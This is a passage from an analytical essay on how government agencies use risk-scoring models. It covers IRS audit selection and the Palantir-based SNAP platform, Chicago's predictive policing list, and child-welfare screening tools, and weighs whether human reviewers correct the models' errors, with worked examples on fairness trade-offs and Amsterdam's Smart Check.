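The IRS kept more human judgment in its process for corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Since March 2021, a model has compared each line on their returns with an expected value and scored the whole return. The IRS uses the model to find cases for training new examiners. Human classifiers review the returns without seeing the scores before the returns go to examiners in the field.

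Hiding the score is a good idea, because a classifier who knows that a return scored 98 out of 100 may look for reasons to agree instead of forming an independent opinion. The agency could then count how often classifiers reject high-scoring returns. Like the DIF classifiers, though, they see only the returns that the model selects.

The IRS chooses which large partnerships to audit by combining a model that searches for outliers with the knowledge of its specialists. These businesses can have several layers of connected partnerships and thousands of partners, so even a skilled examiner may struggle to trace who owes the tax. For tax year 2021, the process led to audits of 82 out of 1,617 possible large partnerships, and those 82 had average assets of more than $10 billion. The IRS is also reviewing a sample of partnerships that the model rated as having no risk, which is one of the few ways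 to learn what a ranking misses.

| Use of the model | What staff do next | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Naming issues on individual returns | Examiners can drop or add issues | Controlled pilot before launch |
| Choosing individual returns (pilot) | The IRS has not decided whether to deploy it | More tax per hour, more no-change audits |
| Choosing corporate returns for training | Classifiers review returns without seeing the score | Tests on past audits, but no specific data since launch |
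| Choosing large partnerships | Staff classify returns before audit | Tests before launch, but no completed audits |

TIGTA concluded that the IRS did not have sufficient processes to evaluate whether its models performed better than earlier methods or met their goals. The models are not necessarily worse, since the older methods sometimes performed poorly. Nearly half of the corporate audits selected by the previous training-case model resulted in no change. But without a sound comparison, the IRS can't know whether the new models choose better cases or only make the process faster.

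The IRS agreed to plan how it would measure the models, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. A federal website that tracks inspector general reports lists TIGTA's recommendations as open.

### One order of priority for the whole agency

The IRS has also been trying to combine its many ways of choosing cases, mainly through the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP), which runs on software from the data-analysis company Palantir.

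SNAP began as a search tool. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2020) described it as a replacement for an older system that fraud staff used to search tax returns and follow up leads. One of SNAP's purposes was to find fraud that models and filters had missed. The IRS said that SNAP used no machine learning and did no "expansive data mining", so investigators still had to decide what to search for.

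The IRS's newer plans seem more ambitious. Don't Mess With Taxes' *AI’s potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears* (2026), a post on a tax blog, summarizes contract documents that WIRED obtained through a records request. In the documents, the IRS complained of a "fragmented landscape" of more than 100 systems and 700 methods for selecting cases, which it blamed for duplicated work, poor understanding of gaps in coverage and a "suboptimal" choice of cases. The new tool was meant to find the "highest-value" cases for audits, debt collection and criminal investigation.

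Orders listed by HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, confirm that the IRS has been paying Palantir for work of this kind. An order for SNAP worth up to $11.8 million began in January 2025. That month, the agency's criminal investigators placed a separate $1.8 million order for a six-month "Case Selection Pilot". An order of up to $2.4 million for "Compliance 2.0 / Case Selection" followed in July. In September, the IRS ordered up to $13.3 million of software and cloud services so that a "Compliance Hub" could build analytic models. A March 2026 order for up to $2.25 million describes SNAP as a platform for fraud detection and compliance analytics.

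These records show what the IRS bought, but not how the software ranks people, how many audits have come from it, or whether those audits found more tax. Some other details come only from press reports. According to a Tax Notes report cited by Money, three AI models were tested under the $1.8 million contract. Fawbush's *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir's AI and Data Tools* says that SNAP was still a pilot, could use only data the IRS already had, and seemed likely to run alongside DIF instead of replacing it. So it is too early to say that Palantir's software decides whom the IRS audits.

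If the project works, a central system could fix some problems. Suppose one unit is about to audit a restaurant over $9,000 in payroll tax while another is investigating the same owner over a $90,000 transfer. With separate systems, the units might not know about each other's cases. A shared list would let the IRS combine the cases and put the larger sum first. It could also reveal, for example, that the IRS has ten methods for examining restaurants and none for examining boat dealers.

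But using a variety of methods also has advantages. Suppose two units use different methods to look for restaurants that hide cash sales, and each finds 40 per cent of them. If their successes are independent, together they find 64 per cent. A central method that found 50 per cent would do better than either unit alone but worse than the two combined. If it replaced them, the agency would also have no other method to compare it with. Many of the 700 methods are surely redundant, so the IRS could cut many of them and still keep a few independent ones.

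Centralization also gives more power to whoever sets the priorities. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* describes Lead and Case Analytics, a different Palantir product that the IRS's criminal investigators have used since 2018. The software links tax returns, bank records and communications to map relationships between people. American Oversight, the watchdog group that obtained the records, objects to putting so much sensitive data in one system with little transparency. The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the criminal division had turned toward investigating left-leaning groups under President Trump's direction.

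The article does not show that anyone used the software for that purpose, but a person who controls one national list can change the work of every office at once. This is useful if the new priority is a fraud scheme that local staff have not noticed, but harmful if the priority is partisan or mistaken. The IRS's focus on overclaimed credits, which contributed to the racial gap in audits, may have been a mistaken priority.

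### Chicago's list of people at risk of violence

Police in Chicago had much less guidance on what to do with a list of people than IRS examiners have on what to do with the issues they receive. In 2013, the department piloted its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people thought to be at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. It gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt.

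In *Predictions Put Into Practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND, a research organization, by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. According to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*, they found that being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and that the city's homicide level did not change. However, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as their counterparts to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received "no practical direction" about what to do with the names.

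The researchers attributed the difference to police using the list to look for suspects after a shooting, according to Fortune (2016). If so, the list mainly changed where officers looked for suspects after a crime. That could have helped solve shootings, if the people arrested were guilty. But it could also have led officers to a familiar name when the evidence pointed to someone else, and it is impossible to tell which happened from arrest figures alone. Because people weren't put on the list at random, some of the difference may also reflect risks that the comparison didn't account for.

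John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed the way the police carried out the program more than the idea of prediction. This is plausible, since a list can't prevent a shooting unless someone does something useful with it. Los Angeles County attached closer supervision to its highest-scoring child-protection cases, and the evaluation cited earlier found fewer deaths and near-deaths there. But the Chicago police never properly tested whether better instructions would have been enough.

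By July 2018, the list had grown to 399,412 people, because the software scored everyone whom the police had arrested in the previous four years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how little the people using the scores understood them. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed members. An officer who believed that everyone with a score was a gang member could see even a low score as a sign of membership.

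Staff also disagreed about the score's purpose. Several senior officers said it was only meant to help choose people for visits offering social services, but the department's written orders also allowed commanders to use it to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The score estimated the chance that someone would be involved in a shooting as victim or offender, so an officer could not tell from it which response made sense.

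From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and the department did not monitor how they did so. It also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble throughout that period would have kept his old score, and someone first arrested in 2017 would have had none.

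The department had little chance to learn from its mistakes. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police replied that they were already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two through five, and the department never obtained the model from the university researchers who built it. The department ended the program on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out.

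The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended removing the scores from police databases. It also told the department to find out whether the other methods its officers use can accurately identify people at risk.

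## What human review can and cannot correct

Before anyone starts an investigation, a member of staff reviews each flag the ranking software raises and can dismiss it. Whether this review corrects a score that is too high depends a lot on what the reviewer knows and has time to do. It cannot correct a score that is too low, because that person's file never reaches a reviewer. The claim that the software is only an aid rests mainly on human review preventing harm from wrong scores, so it fails for people ranked too low.

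### The worked example with a review step

The invented benefit agency flagged 10,000 of its million claims. Of those, 3,000 contained a serious error, while another 17,000 errors fell below the cut-off. Suppose reviewers now read every flagged file before an investigator takes it on. They dismiss 60 per cent of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | Before review | After review |
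|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims with an error | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Flagged claims without an error | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| Precision | 30% | 49% |
| Errors that nobody investigates | 17,000 | 17,300 |
| Recall | 15% | 13.5% |

The reviewers spare 4,200 people a pointless investigation. But they also dismiss 300 correct flags and cannot add any, so more errors go uninvestigated than before. Even a reviewer who dismissed every wrong flag and kept every correct one would miss the 17,000 errors below the cut-off.

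The manager could address some of those errors by lowering the cut-off. Review has cut the investigators' caseload from 10,000 to 5,500, so the agency could also flag the next 10,000 claims, which contain 1,500 errors. If the reviewers do equally well with these, they will pass on 1,350 right flags and 3,400 wrong ones. Investigators would then handle 10,250 cases, about as many as at the start, and find 4,050 errors instead of 3,000, but reviewers would have twice as many claims to check.

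If the agency only wants to reduce its investigations to 5,500, it could flag just the 5,500 highest-ranked claims. If those contained 2,000 errors, the reviewers' selection, with 2,700, would be clearly better. But if they contained 2,600, the agency would be paying people to read 10,000 files to find 100 more errors.

Review can also be intrusive. A claimant loses nothing when a reviewer reads data the agency already holds. But if the reviewer asks her for two years of bank statements, she has to spend time gathering them, and if the reviewer phones her employer, the employer learns about the review. Dismissing the flag afterwards doesn't undo either harm, yet the agency would still count her among the 4,200 people it spared.

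Most of the field evidence on reviewers comes from child-protection hotlines, where staff consider reports with low scores as well as high ones and so can catch a case that the software ranked too low. Tax or benefit reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot correct this kind of error.

### Caseworkers who decided before seeing the score

Researchers rarely hear what reviewers say to each other about a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment and decided which ones to investigate. For some of the reports, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

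The teams read the family's history and the new report, reached a first decision and only then opened the score. If the score matched their decision, they said so and moved on. They found mid-range scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but when one conflicted with their decision, they usually explained why the software was wrong.

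Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because it lacked crucial details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 for an allegation of sexual abuse led the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into an earlier report about the child. Across the scored reports, scores and decisions were not significantly related, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

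Some of the caseworkers' reasons for disagreeing were good. The model used 460 pieces of historical data but nothing from the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Other reasons were guesses about the model, such as the assumption that a parent's criminal record raised the score, when the model did not use criminal records.

In the transcripts, no caseworker questions a score that matched the team's view. This one-sided scrutiny is a weakness, because the team and the model can both be wrong. A family with no history might get a 1 just because the county knows nothing about it, and a team that already wanted to close the case would take the 1 as support.

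In Douglas County, then, people did make the decisions, but the score influenced them so little that the county got little benefit from it. Later practice may have been different, because the recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

### What happened when the scores were wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires staff to investigate certain allegations, including serious physical or sexual abuse. For most other reports, which are mainly about neglect, a call screener gathers information, recommends whether to investigate and then runs the tool. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score, which runs from 1 to 20, and makes the final decision. The first version of the tool also labeled the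 highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

For a while the tool displayed some wrong scores because a fault in the database queries sometimes made it read a zero where the records showed, for instance, earlier contact with the agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Showing staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault provided a rare test of whether reviewers notice errors in real cases.

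Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators who visited the families seem to have agreed with them, opening a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others in that range.

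Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that they corrected these, except at the very top of the scale. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had said. But the nine-point difference is modest, and an inflated score is the error that matters for someone in Nadia's position.

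The tool's score also changed which families received a visit, even though a person made every decision. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after the tool was introduced, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases whose correct score would have qualified them for the mandatory label.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information gives good reason not to. It can lead to an error of omission, in which the reviewer fails to act because the software raised no alarm. For example, a screener might close a report of bruises on a toddler because the risk score is low, at 2. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong alarm. The screener might send an investigator because the score is high, at 19, even though a doctor's letter in the file explains the injury.

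People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore advice that is better than their own judgment, especially after seeing the software get something wrong. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The Douglas County teams may have been closer to this error, though there is no record of whether their decisions were right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to answer for one's decisions reduces it. They also note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with a fact to establish, such as diagnosing a patient or a fault in a machine, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where people expect some mistakes.

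Child-protection screening is largely forecasting. Checking a benefit claim or a tax return is closer to diagnosis, because the person either declared all their wages or did not. Benefit and tax reviewers may therefore be more inclined to trust the software than the caseworkers in these studies were, so the more encouraging results may not apply to them.

Experiments have not always found the bias, however. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction about a person and other information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This suggests that officials don't defer to software more than to experts, but they might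 still follow bad advice from either.

### Whether reviewers correct errors evenly

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person being judged. In their second experiment, with 904 participants, people did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment, which took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

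Kentucky judges showed a similar pattern in real bail decisions. They received a risk score for each defendant but could depart from it. Alex Albright's research, as summarized by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely. Together, these differences widened the racial gap in incarceration.

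An agency can easily overlook this problem. Suppose the 7,000 wrong flags in the worked example fall equally on two groups, and reviewers dismiss 70 per cent of them in one group and 50 per cent in the other. Overall, reviewers still dismiss 60 per cent of the wrong flags, and precision still rises to 49 per cent if they treat the right flags the same way in both groups. But because of the review, 1,750 blameless people in the second group face an investigation, compared with 1,050 in the first.

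Reviewers can also reduce racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County's child welfare staff with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. Just before the paper came out, the county sent better data, and the team repeated the analysis. The revised figures, from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), are as follows.

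| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The hypothetical policy would have investigated more children in both groups, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But even the mandatory label, which covered only about a quarter of the children, applied to 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points that is still larger than the gap in the staff's decisions. Workers told Cheng and colleagues that they looked at each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

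The new data also reversed one of the original results. In the first analysis, the tool alone predicted outcomes 4.5 percentage points more accurately than staff who used it, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and a result that reverses after data cleaning probably can't support one.

The county never let the tool decide alone, so for families the more relevant comparison is with the years before the tool. In the table, the gap barely changes. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a longer period, 2010 to 2020, and found that the tool reduced an 11-point gap in investigation rates by 3.3 points. Two of its three authors helped build the tool. On this evidence, different screeners' decisions became more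 alike, and the gap narrowed mainly among the highest-risk reports, where investigation was the default and staff had less freedom to depart from the software.

These findings are compatible, because staff can make more even decisions than the tool and still become more consistent by using it. But the findings undermine the simple view that the software is biased and the reviewer corrects it.

### Trials in which the score helped

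The best evidence that people and software can do better together comes from another Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that randomly selected which households came with a score. Teams of about five people heard each report read aloud, looked at the score if there was one, and talked until they agreed on what to do. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

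Children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were not, without investigating more families overall or simply choosing those with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on what had recently changed when the family's history was condensed into a number.

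Suppose one family scores 19 and already sees a social worker every week, while another scores 11 but the father, who has a history of violence, has just moved back in. The first family has the higher score, but one more investigation would probably help the second family more. A team that knows both families' circumstances can judge where an investigation would help more, which a model that predicts risk can't do.

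The result needs some caution, partly because hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment. An index combining six kinds of visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Grimon and Mills had not specified that index in advance. The trial also belongs to a research program led by two developers of such tools. It had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, so Grimon and Mills's conclusion that people with the score would make better decisions than the score alone is an estimate.

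In a newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who could see the risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but changed little for other children. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, which may mean the children were safer, though some drop would be expected when children no longer live with the adults people had reported. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

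Effects elsewhere have been small. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by around 1 per cent. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a western county where a technical problem let only the morning teams see the score. Haim and Vaithianathan report that seeing the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but the effect faded over time.

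That last study is weak evidence. Its method depends on comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced, but the data do not reliably show which earlier decisions were made in the morning and which in the afternoon. The draft is also inconsistent about whether investigations of low-risk families rose or fell. Vaithianathan develops tools of this kind, but the result is modest enough that it doesn't look like an attempt to promote them.

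### Why the results differ

The effect of a score seems to depend on when staff see it. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they deliberated, and it influenced what they discussed. In Douglas County, teams saw a similar score after they had decided, and they defended their decisions against it. Allegheny's screeners also made a recommendation before seeing the score, but a supervisor who could see it then made the decision, and the rules favored investigating the highest-risk cases.

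| Place | When staff see the score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County (Eiermann and colleagues) | After a first decision | Two decisions in the transcripts |
| Large Colorado county (Grimon and Mills) | Before the team deliberates | Which children received an investigation, but not how many |
| Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | Alongside the case records | More services and foster care for the highest-risk children |
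| Allegheny County (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | After the screener's recommendation, before the supervisor's decision | More investigations of the highest-risk cases |

No one has isolated the effect of when reviewers see the score, and these counties differ in other ways. But there is probably a trade-off. Reviewers who form an opinion first can check the software independently, as the IRS classifiers do when they read corporate returns without seeing the scores. Seeing the score first can help reviewers decide what to look into, but it may also make them more easily led by it.

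A second difference is whether reviewers had information that the model lacked. In all the hotline studies, staff had the new allegation, which the scores left out. Allegheny's screeners could also open the original records, so they could still read about a past investigation that the faulty software had counted as zero. Nadia's reviewer saw only the month-to-month jumps in wages that had raised her score. He did not have the payslips that explained them, so however conscientious he was, he was mostly repeating the software's analysis.

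Experience also affects how reviewers use a score. Allegheny's screeners had learned to judge reports before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would catch as many errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for concern because it found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without it. Within a few years, an agency with high turnover may lose the staff who can screen reports without a score.

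Reviewers also have limited time. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. At that rate, one reviewer would need 2,000 hours, more than a working year, to check the 10,000 flags in the worked example. At two minutes each, she would finish in about two months but would barely have time to read the summary page, let alone look for anything that contradicts it.

Finally, reviewers have to think about blame. If a screener closes a report with a score of 20 and the child dies, she will be asked why she ignored the warning, but probably nobody will question her for sending an investigator to a family that turns out to be fine. Both changed decisions in the Douglas County transcripts went toward more scrutiny. In another discussion there, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a report because of its score. Allegheny's rules had the same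 asymmetry, since staff needed approval to close a case with the mandatory label but not to investigate one with a low score.

That may be the right policy when a child's life is at stake. It is harder to defend for a benefit claim, where a missed error costs some money but a needless investigation can leave a family without income for weeks. Either way, a reviewer who bears all the risk of dismissing a flag has a reason to pass it on, even if she thinks it is wrong.

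### The argument against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they rest on the false assumption that people can provide it. The evidence he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and do both unevenly.

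His second point is that such a policy can do harm by making a flawed tool acceptable. Suppose a city wants to buy a fraud score with a precision of 5 per cent. The council might refuse if the software opened investigations by itself. But if the vendor promises that a caseworker will check every flag, the council may approve the purchase without asking whether one caseworker can check 400 flags a week. When the tool later harms people, the vendor and the agency can both blame the caseworker because she had the final word.

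Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using a tool. The public would then review the case for the tool, and the agency could adopt it only with democratic approval.

Human review sometimes works. Allegheny's screeners corrected many scores that were too low, and the teams in the Colorado trial seem to have protected children better with the score than without it. Green's claim about what people can do is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover every setting. But these successes don't justify policies that require only "a human in the loop", because the successful reviewers also had information the model lacked and time to discuss it. The Colorado teams and the caseworker with 400 flags would both satisfy such a policy.

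The two sides disagree less about practice than they seem to. If human review works only under certain conditions, an agency that relies on it should have to show that it meets those conditions, which is much of what Green proposes. He is most persuasive about tax and benefit rankings, because almost none of the evidence that review helps comes from those areas.

### Conditions that an outsider can check

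The studies suggest five conditions, each of which an auditor or a court could check without having to read a reviewer's mind.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have information beyond the score | Compare what is on the reviewer's screen with the list of data the model uses |
| They know why the software flagged the case | Read a sample of flags and see whether each gives a reason specific enough to verify |
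| They have the authority and time to dismiss it | Find out who may dismiss a flag, and divide working hours by the number of cases |
| Dismissing a flag brings no penalty | Look at staff targets, and compare the steps needed to dismiss a flag with those needed to pass it on |
| The agency records dismissals and compares them with outcomes | Ask for the results of investigating a random sample of dismissed flags |

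Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers need to see the reasons for a score. Allegheny's tool gave none, yet staff caught many of its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that reasons might have exposed the fault sooner, because someone would have noticed a zero that should have been a five, but that a summary might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. The case for giving reasons is stronger when reviewers, unlike Allegheny's staff, have no phone call to draw on. Dutch officials who had to review flagged benefit claims without knowing why the software had picked them could hardly tell what they should check.

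Agencies are most likely to neglect the fifth condition. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before Allegheny had its tool, screeners never learned what happened to the families they screened, whether or not they had sent investigators. People who get no feedback have little chance to improve, and an agency without outcome data can't tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

The share of flags that reviewers dismiss does not show how accurate they are. In the worked example, they dismissed 4,500 of 10,000 flags, but they could have reached the same total by dismissing 45 per cent of the files unread to get through the pile. To check, the agency could investigate a random sample of 200 dismissed claims. About 13 will contain an error if the reviewers are as good as the example assumes, compared with about 60 if they are dismissing flags blindly. The agency could also break the results down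 by group to look for selective adherence, though it would need a larger sample.

An agency could safely repeat Allegheny's accident by taking old cases with known outcomes, raising some of the scores and lowering others, and giving the files to reviewers who had not seen them before. If reviewers dismiss as many flags when the scores are inflated as when the same files carry the correct scores, they are relying on the file rather than the score. If they pass on most of the flags with inflated scores, the agency should stop telling people that its reviewers will catch the software's mistakes.

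## Which groups are ranked higher and whether models can be corrected

Reviewers can dismiss flags unevenly, but some groups may already be flagged more often than others, even when the software has no data on who belongs to them. In the UK, DWP uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit. According to *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), a summary by IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in the UK, nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But by DWP's count, the model refers non-UK nationals for a check 2.27 times as often as UK nationals.

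### How a model can rank a group higher without seeing it

A proxy is an input that stands in for information the model lacks. Suppose a model adds points to the score of anyone who has had three or more addresses in five years, and this applies to 40 per cent of recent migrants and 10 per cent of everyone else. Recent migrants then get the extra points four times as often, although the model has no field for nationality. Deleting the address count would end that effect, but other inputs, such as the length of a person's work record, may carry much of the same information. If developers delete all of them, the model may have too little information left to predict well.

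The data can also be worse for some groups. A benefit office can check a lifelong resident's wages against years of records, but it may have only a few months of records for someone who arrived last spring. If the software adds points to a person's risk score whenever it can't confirm a figure, newcomers will get those points more often.

Benefit rules also make some claims easier to get wrong. Suppose Nadia, whose hours vary, has to report her income every month and has a 2 per cent chance of making a mistake each time. Over a year, she has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one mistake, while a pensioner who reports once a year has a 2 per cent chance. Nadia is no less honest than the pensioner, but a model that ranks her higher is correct about the risk of error. Letting her report less often would reduce that risk, but removing inputs from the model would not.

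### Three measures of fairness

People who call a ranking fair can mean different things. Equal flag rates mean the software flags the same share of each group. Equal precision means the same share of flags is correct in each group. Equal false-positive rates mean the software flags the same share of each group's blameless members.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 100 people have an error in their claim, and in group B, 200 do. The software flags 95 people in group A, 50 of whom have an error. The agency can choose a cut-off for group B that matches group A on one of the measures.

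| | People flagged | Wrong flags | Flag rate | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95 | 45 | 9.5% | 53% | 5% |
| Group B, same flag rate | 95 | 20 | 9.5% | 79% | 2.5% |
| Group B, same false-positive rate | 140 | 40 | 14% | 71% | 5% |
| Group B, same precision | 228 | 108 | 22.8% | 53% | 13.5% |

With equal precision, the same share of flags are correct in both groups, but a blameless person in group B is 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as one in group A. With equal flag rates, blameless people in group B are less likely to be investigated than those in group A, but the agency misses 125 errors in group B and only 50 in group A.

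The conflict follows from the definitions, which give this formula:

false-positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall, the one with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate, unless the model flags no one wrongly. In the example, the agency could match both precision and the false-positive rate, but only by finding 22 per cent of group B's errors instead of 50. Even a perfect model would flag group B twice as often as group A, because errors are twice as common in group B. For the same reason, perfect prediction of overclaimed credits would still have led the US tax agency to audit Black claimants more often.

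### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented attempt to build a fair model is Smart Check, which Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and send those they find suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted software to select the applications to investigate instead, flag fewer people and be right more often, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

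The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The software flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

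The developers of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that the model could pick up past caseworkers' biases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that journalists designed and the city ran on its data. It also reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

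For its main fairness test, the city calculated the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model's fairness results depended heavily on the measure used.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
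| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except precision. These figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. A defender of the model could therefore say that it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often because more of their applications had problems, but that argument depends on how accurately staff judged which applications had problems.

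In a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

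### Reweighting the data

The developers tried to correct the model by changing how much each training case counted. They gave less weight to problem applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to their problem-free applications, and did the reverse for people with a Western nationality.

Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, with 60 non-Western and 45 Western applicants labeled as problem cases. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, both groups have a weighted total of 52.5 problem cases. Having several addresses then no longer raises the score just because it is more common among non-Western applicants. This reweighting makes the model more accurate if past caseworkers were too hard on those applicants. If the labels were right, it makes the model less accurate in order to spread the burden evenly, a trade-off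 a city may still reasonably choose.

The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown. Full-time parents already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and that gap had widened too.

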